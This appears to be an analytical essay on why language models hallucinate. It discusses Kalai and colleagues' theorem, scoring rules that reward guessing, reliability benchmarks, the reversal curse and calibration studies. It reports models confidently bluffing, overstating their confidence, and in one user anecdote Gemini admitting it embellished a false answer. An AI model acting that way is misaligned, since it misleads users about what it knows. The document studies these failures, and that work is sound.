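In 2023, a lawyer who used ChatGPT for a legal brief cited cases that didn't exist, which illustrates the claim about justification. A citation is supposed to be a reason to believe a claim, but the model had produced the citations in the same way as the claims they were meant to support. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is therefore weak evidence for it. But some outputs have a justification that doesn't depend on how the model produced them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In formal verification, a program checks every step of a proof. Quattrociocchi and colleagues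 object that adding tools to a model makes it more convincing without giving it more knowledge. That objection can hold for web search, when a chatbot cites a page that doesn't support its claim, but it is hard to maintain for a proof checker, which rejects invalid steps however convincing they look.

In discussing whether chatbots aim at truth, Hicks and colleagues described a system whose developers trained it to predict text and then had people judge whether the results were sensible. Post-training now also rewards answers that match a known solution. This is a problem for their argument, because they suggest that a selection process can give a system something like intentions, and they compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection. If selecting for human-like text gives a chatbot the goal of seeming human, selecting for correct answers should give it, at least in part, the goal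 of being correct.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that training on human feedback merely adjusts statistical tendencies and creates no goals. One could dismiss human goals the same way, since evolution and learning merely adjusted the tendencies of nerve cells. A stronger reply for critics is that the reward depends on the grader's verdict, so a false answer that fools the grader gets the same reward as a true one. Graders can check a sum far more easily than a claim about an obscure medieval bishop, so training can make a model sensitive to truth in arithmetic but leave it close to Frankfurt's student on bishops.

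Nor does indifference rule out knowledge. A student who cares only about grades can know perfectly well when a battle took place.

### Repeating and varying easy questions

The critics' best evidence is that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. People who know a fact generally give it every time, however the question is worded. The model that named either Berlin or Hamburg as Germany's capital, depending on the wording, did not do this.

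Google DeepMind published a test of this kind, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer without special training. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam; the answer is four. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, and a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

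The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues also report a lenient score, which credits a model for succeeding at least once in repeated attempts. The five best models scored 100% on it, and even the weakest scored nearly 99%. They interpret the difference between the two scores as a gap between what models can do and what they do reliably. But the lenient score may overstate a model's ability, because a model whose answers vary between three, four and five mugs will eventually answer "four" without having counted them properly.

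Astra's errors are also unevenly distributed. It got 97.8% of single answers right. If every attempt had that same chance of being right, independently of the others, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families, and it is steady on most of the rest. If unsteady answers count as evidence against knowledge, steady ones should count as evidence for it. Marcus's version of the view can be tested this way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reject both kinds of evidence, because they hold that "mode persistence is not belief".

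However, the exam reveals fairly little about factual knowledge. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as losing track of a path in an image or miscounting objects, which no stored fact would have prevented. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that only 57 of the 136 families consist of text alone.

Kelly and colleagues also chose original questions that were hard for machines. They kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. According to Faisal, human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. We don't usually conclude from one miscount that a person can't count. The raters didn't have to answer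 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

### Reversed questions

A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can normally say who her son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models of that period often couldn't do this. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as which fictional composer wrote a particular work. Models that had learned a fact in one direction did no better than chance when asked to recall it in the other.

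Training explains much of this. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to predict her name after his. Training the model to predict his name after hers takes other text that puts the names in that order, and few people write about celebrities' parents except in connection with the celebrity.

These results no longer show what current models can do, but they still bear on how models store facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues found that models reversed a statement much more successfully when it was in the prompt than when they had learned it through further training. The models could evidently follow the logic but had trouble retrieving the learned fact in reverse.

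That supports Marcus's complaint, because a proper record of Mary Lee Pfeiffer would list her son. It gives less support to the stronger claim that models know nothing. Someone learning French may recognise *parapluie* at once as "umbrella" but fail to recall the French word when they need it. We would still say that this person knows what *parapluie* means, even though they find it easier to translate from French than into it.

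## The case that false answers are guesses that training rewards

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the April 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares a chatbot's wrong answers to a student's guesses in an exam. If a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can only raise the student's score.

Alexander gives an extreme example of this, an exam essay by an imaginary student who knows nothing about the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. In the essay, Thomas Edison invents it in 1910, it makes cheap gin out of cotton, and a historian called John Smith has written the standard book on it. The chance that this is right might be one in a million, but that is still better than leaving the page blank. Alexander remembers only one classmate who ever tried this, in a presentation, and it was embarrassing enough to explain why most people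 don't.

Nothing like shame discourages a model from guessing during training, and over trillions of words even absurd guesses are sometimes rewarded. On Alexander's account, models therefore make things up by default. He thinks they sometimes decline to because companies use post-training to reduce the habit to a level the companies find acceptable. He originally called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. Lying would require the model to have a truer answer than the one it gives, but it is giving its best guess, whether or not anything inside it registers that it is guessing.

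Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten preferred the word "confabulation", because patients who confabulate believe what they say, whereas a bluffing student doesn't. Another said the comparison works only in a classroom, since a doctor who bluffed like that student would be a quack. A third pointed out that most people stop guessing once they hear that "I don't know" won't count against them, while models often keep guessing when nobody is scoring them. The third objection is fair if Alexander means that a chatbot weighs the odds each time it answers, but it is weaker if guessing is a habit formed in training, when it was rewarded.

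The essay also claims that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. Commenters correctly objected that pretraining does punish wrong guesses. Its logarithmic penalty grows as the probability of the real text falls, so any probability the model gives to wrong continuations increases the penalty. Suppose an obituary gives a stranger's birthday as 1 April, and the model could have spread its probability in one of three ways before reading the date.

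| The model's probabilities | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1/365 on each date | 5.9 |
| 99% on 3 July, the rest spread over the other dates | 10.5 |
| 99% on "I don't know", the rest spread over all the dates | 10.5 |

Pretraining heavily penalizes a confident prediction of the wrong date, but it also heavily penalizes "I don't know", because the obituary didn't contain those words. The program gets the lowest penalty on average by spreading the probability evenly across the 365 dates, which accurately expresses its ignorance. A falsehood appears only when the program draws one of those dates and displays it without its probability. So Alexander's conclusion holds for pretraining, but because abstaining is penalized too heavily, not because wrong guesses go unpenalized.

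### Writing true sentences and recognising them

A paper in *Nature* turns this reasoning into a theorem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed the argument of their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. Their opening example is a question they put to three chatbots in November 2025: what does PGGB stand for? GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of them declined. (The Production Guild of Great Britain uses those initials.)

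The theorem shows that a pretrained model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true, though false statements in the training text would explain some errors of this kind.

The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones of the kind found in the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to sort the true from the false. Any language model can be put to this use, because it assigns a probability to every statement. One simply counts a statement as true if its probability is above a cut-off, which Kalai and colleagues set at 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. They then prove that

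error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures how far the model's output departs from the statistics of the text. It is calculated over all the statements with a probability above the cut-off, as the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the text.

The inequality is easiest to follow for one person whose birthday is not in the training data. Of the 365 possible statements, one is true and 364 are false, and the model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. That is wrong for the true half of the pile, an error rate of 50%. Doubling this gives 100%, and subtracting 1/364 leaves 99.7%. δ is zero because no date's probability is above the cut-off. The result matches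 the error rate of a model that names one of the 365 dates at random.

The example also shows where the factor of 2 comes from. A model that can't recognise a single true statement can still label half of the pile correctly by calling everything false, but that strategy doesn't help when it has to write a date itself.

If the model has learned a birthday, its error rate in judging that birthday is zero, so the theorem doesn't force any falsehoods. The same goes for spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare spelling and birthdays to labels on photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to read a pet's birthday from its picture.

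Missing facts are only one reason a model can judge poorly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. The question contained all the information the model needed, but the model processes text in tokens such as "EEP" rather than in letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1. The theorem covers this kind of error too, although it is a stretch to call the error a guess at something the model had never learned.

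### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will encounter a birthday it never saw in training, suppose its training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once.

If each of the 1,000 statements in turn had been the last to arrive, the person would have been new in 200 cases, and an earlier statement would already have given the birthday in the other 800. So the next statement of this kind has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and statisticians use it to estimate, for example, the share of animals in a habitat that belong to species nobody has yet caught.

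In about 20% of cases, a pretrained model that imitates this text will state a birthday for someone it never read about. It will get 364 out of 365 of these wrong, which gives an overall error rate of 19.9%. This illustrates the second main result, that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The proof also describes a model with an error rate barely above this minimum, which memorises every birthday it has seen and picks dates at random for everyone else.

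The 200 single-mention birthdays serve only to estimate how many people are missing from the text altogether. The model may get all 200 right, since it may have memorised them.

The calculation depends on strong assumptions: all the training text is true; each question has one right answer and one way of writing it; nobody's birthday gives a clue to anyone else's; users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them; and the model's output matches the statistics of the text, so that δ is close to zero. Real text contains errors, and the same fact can be written in many ways. Both would raise the error rate. Questions about celebrities would lower it, because their birthdays appear many times in the text.

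The theorem also guarantees less than 20%. Its lower bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts both 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* from that figure, where *N* is the number of training statements. For 1,000 statements the second term is about 2.4, so the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. If the share of single mentions stays at 20%, the bound is about 8% for a million statements and 18% for 100 million. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so the weak bound for small samples matters little in practice.

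References to books and articles fit the theorem about rare facts less well. Publishers' pages, CVs and other articles repeat them, so few should appear only once, yet invented references are among the best-known chatbot errors. The theorem sets a minimum error rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it, but the invented references need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which is close to Gary Marcus's complaint that neural networks keep no separate record for each individual.

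### Two senses of "calibrated"

Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, from 2023, was titled *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the *Nature* paper concludes that well-behaved chatbots "should be poorly calibrated", which sounds like a recommendation to be overconfident. But OpenAI's summary says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure.

These claims are compatible because "calibrated" has two senses. In the theorem, it means that δ is small, so the model produces its high-probability statements as often as they occur in the text. In the more familiar sense, it means that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. As an example, we could ask three models for the birthdays of 1,000 people they never read about, when the training text always gives a date.

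| The model's reply | Does its output match the text? | Does its confidence match its accuracy? | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date drawn at random, with confidence of 1/365 | Yes | Yes | about 997 |
| "I don't know", with confidence of 1/365 in each date | No | Yes | 0 |
| "3 July" every time, with full confidence | No | No | about 997 |

The model that says "I don't know" has as little information about birthdays as the one that picks dates at random, and its confidence is just as accurate. But its δ is as large as it can be, because it no longer imitates text in which people state birthdays. In this sense, a well-behaved chatbot is "poorly calibrated". Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, but it imitates human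 writing very badly.

Post-training can thus remove falsehoods without making confidence less accurate. In a talk about the work, Vempala called the aim "behavioral calibration", meaning that a model should decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below a chosen level. He also cited OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 as a case in which post-training reduced both calibration and hallucination. But the questions in those charts had four options and no "I don't know", so the model's probability of answering B was also its confidence that B was right. GPT-4 therefore lost calibration in the familiar sense, and that loss does not benefit users.

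### When guessing pays

Hallucinations may not be inevitable after pretraining, but many survive post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is then worth 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. The suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a bluff could still score higher than "I don't know".

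The traditional remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. The *BAS* rule starts from a confidence threshold and sets the penalty to match, but one can also start from the penalty. Let *L* be the number of points lost for an error, and *q* the chance that an answer is right. Answering then earns on average

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × *L*

and abstaining earns zero. Answering is better when *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *L*, which rearranges to

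*q* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

Some school exams already work like this. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described a British mathematics contest with five options per question. It gives 4 points for a right answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one, so *L* is a quarter and the threshold is 20%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who can rule out even one option should guess, which seems fair, since ruling it out took some knowledge.

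A test of two of OpenAI's smaller models illustrates the effect of scoring by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with nothing added and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question: right / wrong / no answer | 16.0% / 20.8% / 63.2% | 20.6% / 76.8% / 2.6% |
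| Told to guess: right / wrong / no answer | 21.8% / 76.7% / 1.5% | 20.2% / 79.3% / 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. (OpenAI's earlier figures for the two models differ somewhat but show the same pattern.) With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2. When both models are told that wrong guesses carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the bare questions came from declining to answer more often.

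When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions, which raised the share of all questions it got right by about 6 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. When it chose for itself which questions to answer, it was right 43% of the time. The answers it withheld were therefore mostly poor guesses, as Alexander's account would predict. But 43% is less than half, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

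### Putting the penalty in the question

If a test hides its penalty for errors, a model can't adjust how confident it should be before answering, because a wrong answer might lose 1 point or 9. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", test questions that state the scoring for wrong answers and abstentions. A model could then guess freely in a quiz and hold back when the penalty for errors is high, as people do.

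They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also wanted to know whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In the method they chose, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If the answers disagree, the reply becomes "I don't know". In the table, each pair of numbers gives the result without this check and then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores in the paper.

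| | Right answers, bare question | Wrong answers, bare question | Score when told to guess | Score when told the terms for a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

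For three of the four models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. But it also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy on the bare questions would reject the check for all four. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

The result at zero comes from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with having the model pick the better of its two answers. This shows that an extra attempt helps a model that is allowed to guess, but not that the same hallucination-reducing method wins under every rule.

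Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, although the scoring terms were included with each question. (The instructions expressed the penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, which at a penalty of 3 was 75% of the credit for a right answer.) Saying "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model attempted were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

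Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence, but a model could also estimate its chances fairly well and fail to apply the rule. The scores would look the same either way. The models responded to the instructions but abstained far too rarely. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% when told to guess.

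### Do leaderboards make models guess?

No one trained a model in this experiment. It shows which methods a scoreboard would favour, but it doesn't show that scoreboards have made chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data, designs and training methods based on benchmark scores, so they tend to keep whatever raises the scores. This is plausible but indirect, and OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

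The history of SimpleQA supports them up to a point. Wei and colleagues designed it to reward a model that skips questions it is unsure of, but companies often report plain accuracy on it anyway. Google later produced a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of its questions, scored by the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This gives abstention some value, since one more answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model that scores 0.5 should still answer when it has a one-in-three chance of being right.

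Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes its own results for Google's test on its *SimpleQA Verified* page and scores them by plain accuracy instead. Since 27 August 2026, it has also told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. This instruction is an open rubric with a penalty of zero, though it also looks like the practice that Kalai and colleagues complain about. A model that usually declines when unsure no longer loses marks for its caution, provided it will guess when asked, but it can't gain any for it either.

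Epoch AI made the change because models differed so much in how often they declined. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Some of this difference may reflect how much each model knows. But the earlier Gemini 3 Pro declined only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions in the *Nature* experiment and got 28% wrong, so it was clearly answering many questions it should have declined. Leaderboards probably add to the pressure to guess, but Google and Anthropic compete on much the same ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's results show that a company can resist that pressure.

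Users may also encourage chatbots to guess. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten used both ChatGPT and Gemini to research a story and preferred Gemini because its answers were more detailed. Then Gemini gave an answer the commenter recognised as false and, when challenged, replied that it had embellished. If people rate confident detail highly and seldom check it, training on their ratings will reward guessing even if every benchmark deducts points for errors.

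It also seems much easier to make models guess than to make them stop. After Epoch AI's instruction, the models it retested declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. All four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero when warned of penalties of 3 and 9. We would expect these results if training had rewarded answering far more than abstaining, but they don't show whether the reward came from benchmarks, users' ratings or pretraining.

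### Wrong answers that are not guesses

A guess here is an answer that has a low chance of being right according to the model's own probabilities. Some false answers aren't guesses, because the model also gives a high probability to a mistake that many writers repeat. Kalai and colleagues mention this source of error as "garbage in, garbage out", and note that post-training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But their scoring reform wouldn't help with these errors. A model that gives a popular myth a probability of 95% will assert it even when a wrong answer loses 9 points, and that is the right choice under the scoring rule.

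The consistency check gives a rough idea of how many wrong answers might be of this kind. An arbitrary guess, such as the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, will usually change on the second attempt, and the check will replace it with "I don't know", but a learned misconception will come up twice and pass. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined to answer a third of the questions without the check.

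These shares are probably too high as estimates of misconceptions, because two matching answers are weak evidence of one. A model that gives one wrong name a probability of 70% will repeat it in about half of all pairs of attempts, even though that probability is far from certainty. The judge may also have counted some differing answers as matching. Even so, guesses that change every time, which are the easiest to catch, can't account for all the errors on SimpleQA.

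In other cases, the model gives a wrong answer even though it can produce the right one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked Google's AI search mode to list all of Agatha Christie's novels with their murderers. For *The Mystery of the Blue Train*, it named two characters whom the story falsely accuses, but when asked about that novel alone, it named the real murderer. That error looks like a slip made while compiling a long list. For *Elephants Can Remember*, it gave one wrong account in the list and a different one when asked separately, which looks much more like guessing. A penalty for wrong answers might lead a model to leave the *Blue Train* entry blank, but asking about that novel alone produced the right name.

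## The case that the main fault is doubt left unspoken

A chatbot that is unsure who committed the murder in *The Mystery of the Blue Train* can give a name and say it isn't sure, rather than state the name as fact or leave the entry blank. This option is central to the position of Yona and colleagues, who define a wrong name with an honest warning as a hypothesis for the user to consider, not a hallucination. They compare a trustworthy chatbot to a good doctor. Patients don't expect a doctor to know everything, but they do expect to hear which diagnosis is certain and which one the doctor is still testing.

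This view is compatible with the idea that training rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues want models to say "I don't know" more often, while Yona and colleagues would let a model keep guessing as long as it labels its guesses.

### What declining to answer costs

Yona and colleagues simulate a model that gets 25% of questions wrong when it answers everything. Its confidence is well calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer some questions, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an area of 0.85 it still loses about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only from about 0.95. They put most published results for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85.

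For 100 questions, and taking the 5% as a share of all the questions asked, the simulation works out as follows.

| | Answers everything | Declines when unsure (0.71) | Declines when unsure (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 75 | 36 | 54 |
| Wrong answers given | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 39 | 21 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the middle column, the model withholds almost twice as many right answers as wrong ones. If it answered those 59 questions with "I'm not sure, but I think it was…", the user would get 39 more right answers, plus 20 wrong ones marked as doubtful.

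Yona and colleagues say that the trade-off between trust and usefulness "dissolves" once models do this. That is too strong, because a hedge separates right answers from wrong ones no better than a refusal does. In this example, 88% of the plain answers are right, but so are 66% of the hedged ones. A user who can accept only 5 errors in 100 questions still has to ignore or check the hedged answers.

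When a chatbot's answer is marked as uncertain, the user can decide what to do with it. Someone settling a bet about an old film can act on an answer that is probably right, while a pharmacist can use the specific name in the answer to look it up. If the model declines to answer, both users get the same refusal and neither can make that decision.

### Matching words to internal confidence

Yona and colleagues want models to show "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the confidence a model's words convey matches its internal confidence in each answer. A model should say "I'm confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" when it might well give a conflicting one. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, should have said each time that it was guessing.

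Calibration is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because it concerns averages. A model that said it was "about 60% sure" of every answer would be perfectly calibrated if 60% of them were right, but it would still be unfaithful if it repeated some of those answers every time it was asked and changed others at each attempt.

Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is achievable even if eliminating errors is not. Faithful uncertainty only requires a model's wording to match its own probabilities, which are available inside the system, while eliminating errors would require its answers to match the world, which can't be checked from inside the system. A model with 60% confidence in an answer needs to word it in a way that conveys 60% confidence, whether or not the answer is true.

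The same signal would help a chatbot that can search the web. The chatbot could look up an obscure person's birthday but skip the search for a famous one. If a web page contradicted its answer, it could decide how much weight to give the page based on how sure it had been beforehand. Yona and colleagues point out that current search systems do this poorly and often search when they don't need to.

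Teaching a model to hedge faithfully is awkward, though, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows, and developers usually teach a new style of answer with a fixed set of examples. The model learns false doubt from examples that answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, and false confidence from examples that confidently state facts it hasn't stored. The examples also go out of date as the model learns more.

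A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, without using its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues regard this as imitating the style of uncertainty without the substance. These hedges could still serve readers fairly well, even though they aren't faithful to the model's confidence, because chatbots get obscure facts wrong more often.

### How sure models say they are

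If unspoken doubt is the main fault, we would expect models to sound more confident than their accuracy justifies. Researchers usually test this by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, which is easier to score than phrases like "probably" or "I think".

Wu and colleagues compared several ways of asking a model how confident it is. In direct elicitation, the model gives an answer and a percentage together. In self-reflection, it answers first, and a second prompt asks how likely the answer is to be right. In the "top-*k*" method, it lists *k* candidate answers (here three) with a probability for each, and the researchers take the most probable one.

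They then sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence and measured the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. For twelve models questioned directly, this error ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points on SimpleQA, but only from about 3 to 14 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives the results for four of the models on these tests and on AIME, a mathematics competition.

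| | SimpleQA: right / error | MedQA: right / error | AIME: right / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 8.5% / 84.1 | 80.8% / 14.2 | 15.0% / 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% / 70.5 | 91.3% / 3.5 | 11.7% / 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% / 52.7 | 92.1% / 2.6 | 66.7% / 17.6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% / 58.5 | 91.0% / 2.6 | 75.0% / 7.2 |

These models may look better calibrated in medicine than in trivia only because they express high confidence everywhere and the medical questions are easy enough to justify it. Adding the two numbers in a cell gives an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence, which is close to the true average when the model is overconfident throughout. For Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the sums are about 93%, 95% and nearly 100%. Phi-4 therefore expressed about as much confidence when it got one question in twelve right as when it got four in five right. For GPT-oss-120b,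 an open model from OpenAI, the sums are about 71%, 94% and 82%, so it lowered its confidence on the questions it was bad at, but not nearly enough.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how well a user would do by relying on the percentages. They applied their scoring rule, in which the penalty for a wrong answer rises with the user's confidence threshold, and assumed that users accept an answer when the model's stated confidence, *s*, is at least as high as that threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer then earns

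*s*

and a wrong one earns

*s* + ln(1 − *s*)

A wrong answer given with 60% confidence loses 0.32 points, while one given with 99% confidence loses 3.6. Ignoring the model scores zero. On SimpleQA, all twelve models scored below zero, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. On average, users who took the percentages at face value would have done better to ignore the models.

Simple remedies helped. With the top-*k* method, the score of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, rose from −2.97 to −0.25, perhaps because giving percentages to two rival answers leaves less for the first. Adjusting the percentages using a separate set of questions with known answers cut the calibration error of five models from 61–89 points to 2–6.

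But relabelling raised their scores only to about zero (0.024 for Llama 3.3 and 0.004 for Phi-4). Assigning each model's overall accuracy to every one of its answers would score about the same, 0.020 for Llama and 0.004 for Phi-4. Relabelling removed the exaggeration, but the corrected percentages barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models may have had a better internal signal that their percentages didn't reflect, or they may have had none, in which case there was little doubt to express.

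### Newer models on a harder exam

Most of the models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects, provides figures for some newer ones. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) reported in *Nature* that leading models showed low accuracy and poor calibration on the exam. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, calculates calibration error from the confidence each model states. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

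The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the 1 May 2026 leaderboard. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 Pro come from a version of the article with the 18 February leaderboard.

| | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
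| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 |

Amazon released Nova Pro in December 2024 and Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, so the first two rows show roughly where models stood in early 2025. The error has fallen considerably since then, but this needn't mean that models now express less confidence. Between Nova Pro and Muse Spark, the error fell by 30 points while accuracy rose by 36. If a model kept stating the same high confidence, its error would fall by about as much, because the gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrinks as more answers are right. These figures are consistent with Yona and colleagues' argument that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and little from recognising the limits of what is stored.

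However, models differ in how much doubt they express. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar accuracy, but their calibration errors differ by 13 points, so GPT-5.4 Pro must be expressing more doubt. Developers have released stronger models since May, and higher accuracy alone should have reduced their calibration error further.

Part of the measured overconfidence comes from the exam itself. Its makers selected questions that leading models of 2024 got wrong, which made those models look worse than they would have on a random sample. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, and the exam's makers partly confirmed this. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question looks overconfident. But wrong official answers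 affect only some of the exam and couldn't by themselves produce errors of 40 or 50 points.

### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 suggested that post-training damages calibration. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same mathematics problems and found a less simple effect.

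In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right. In on-policy distillation, it also wrote its own solutions, but the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token. The researchers measured internal confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next tokens, not by asking the model how sure it was.

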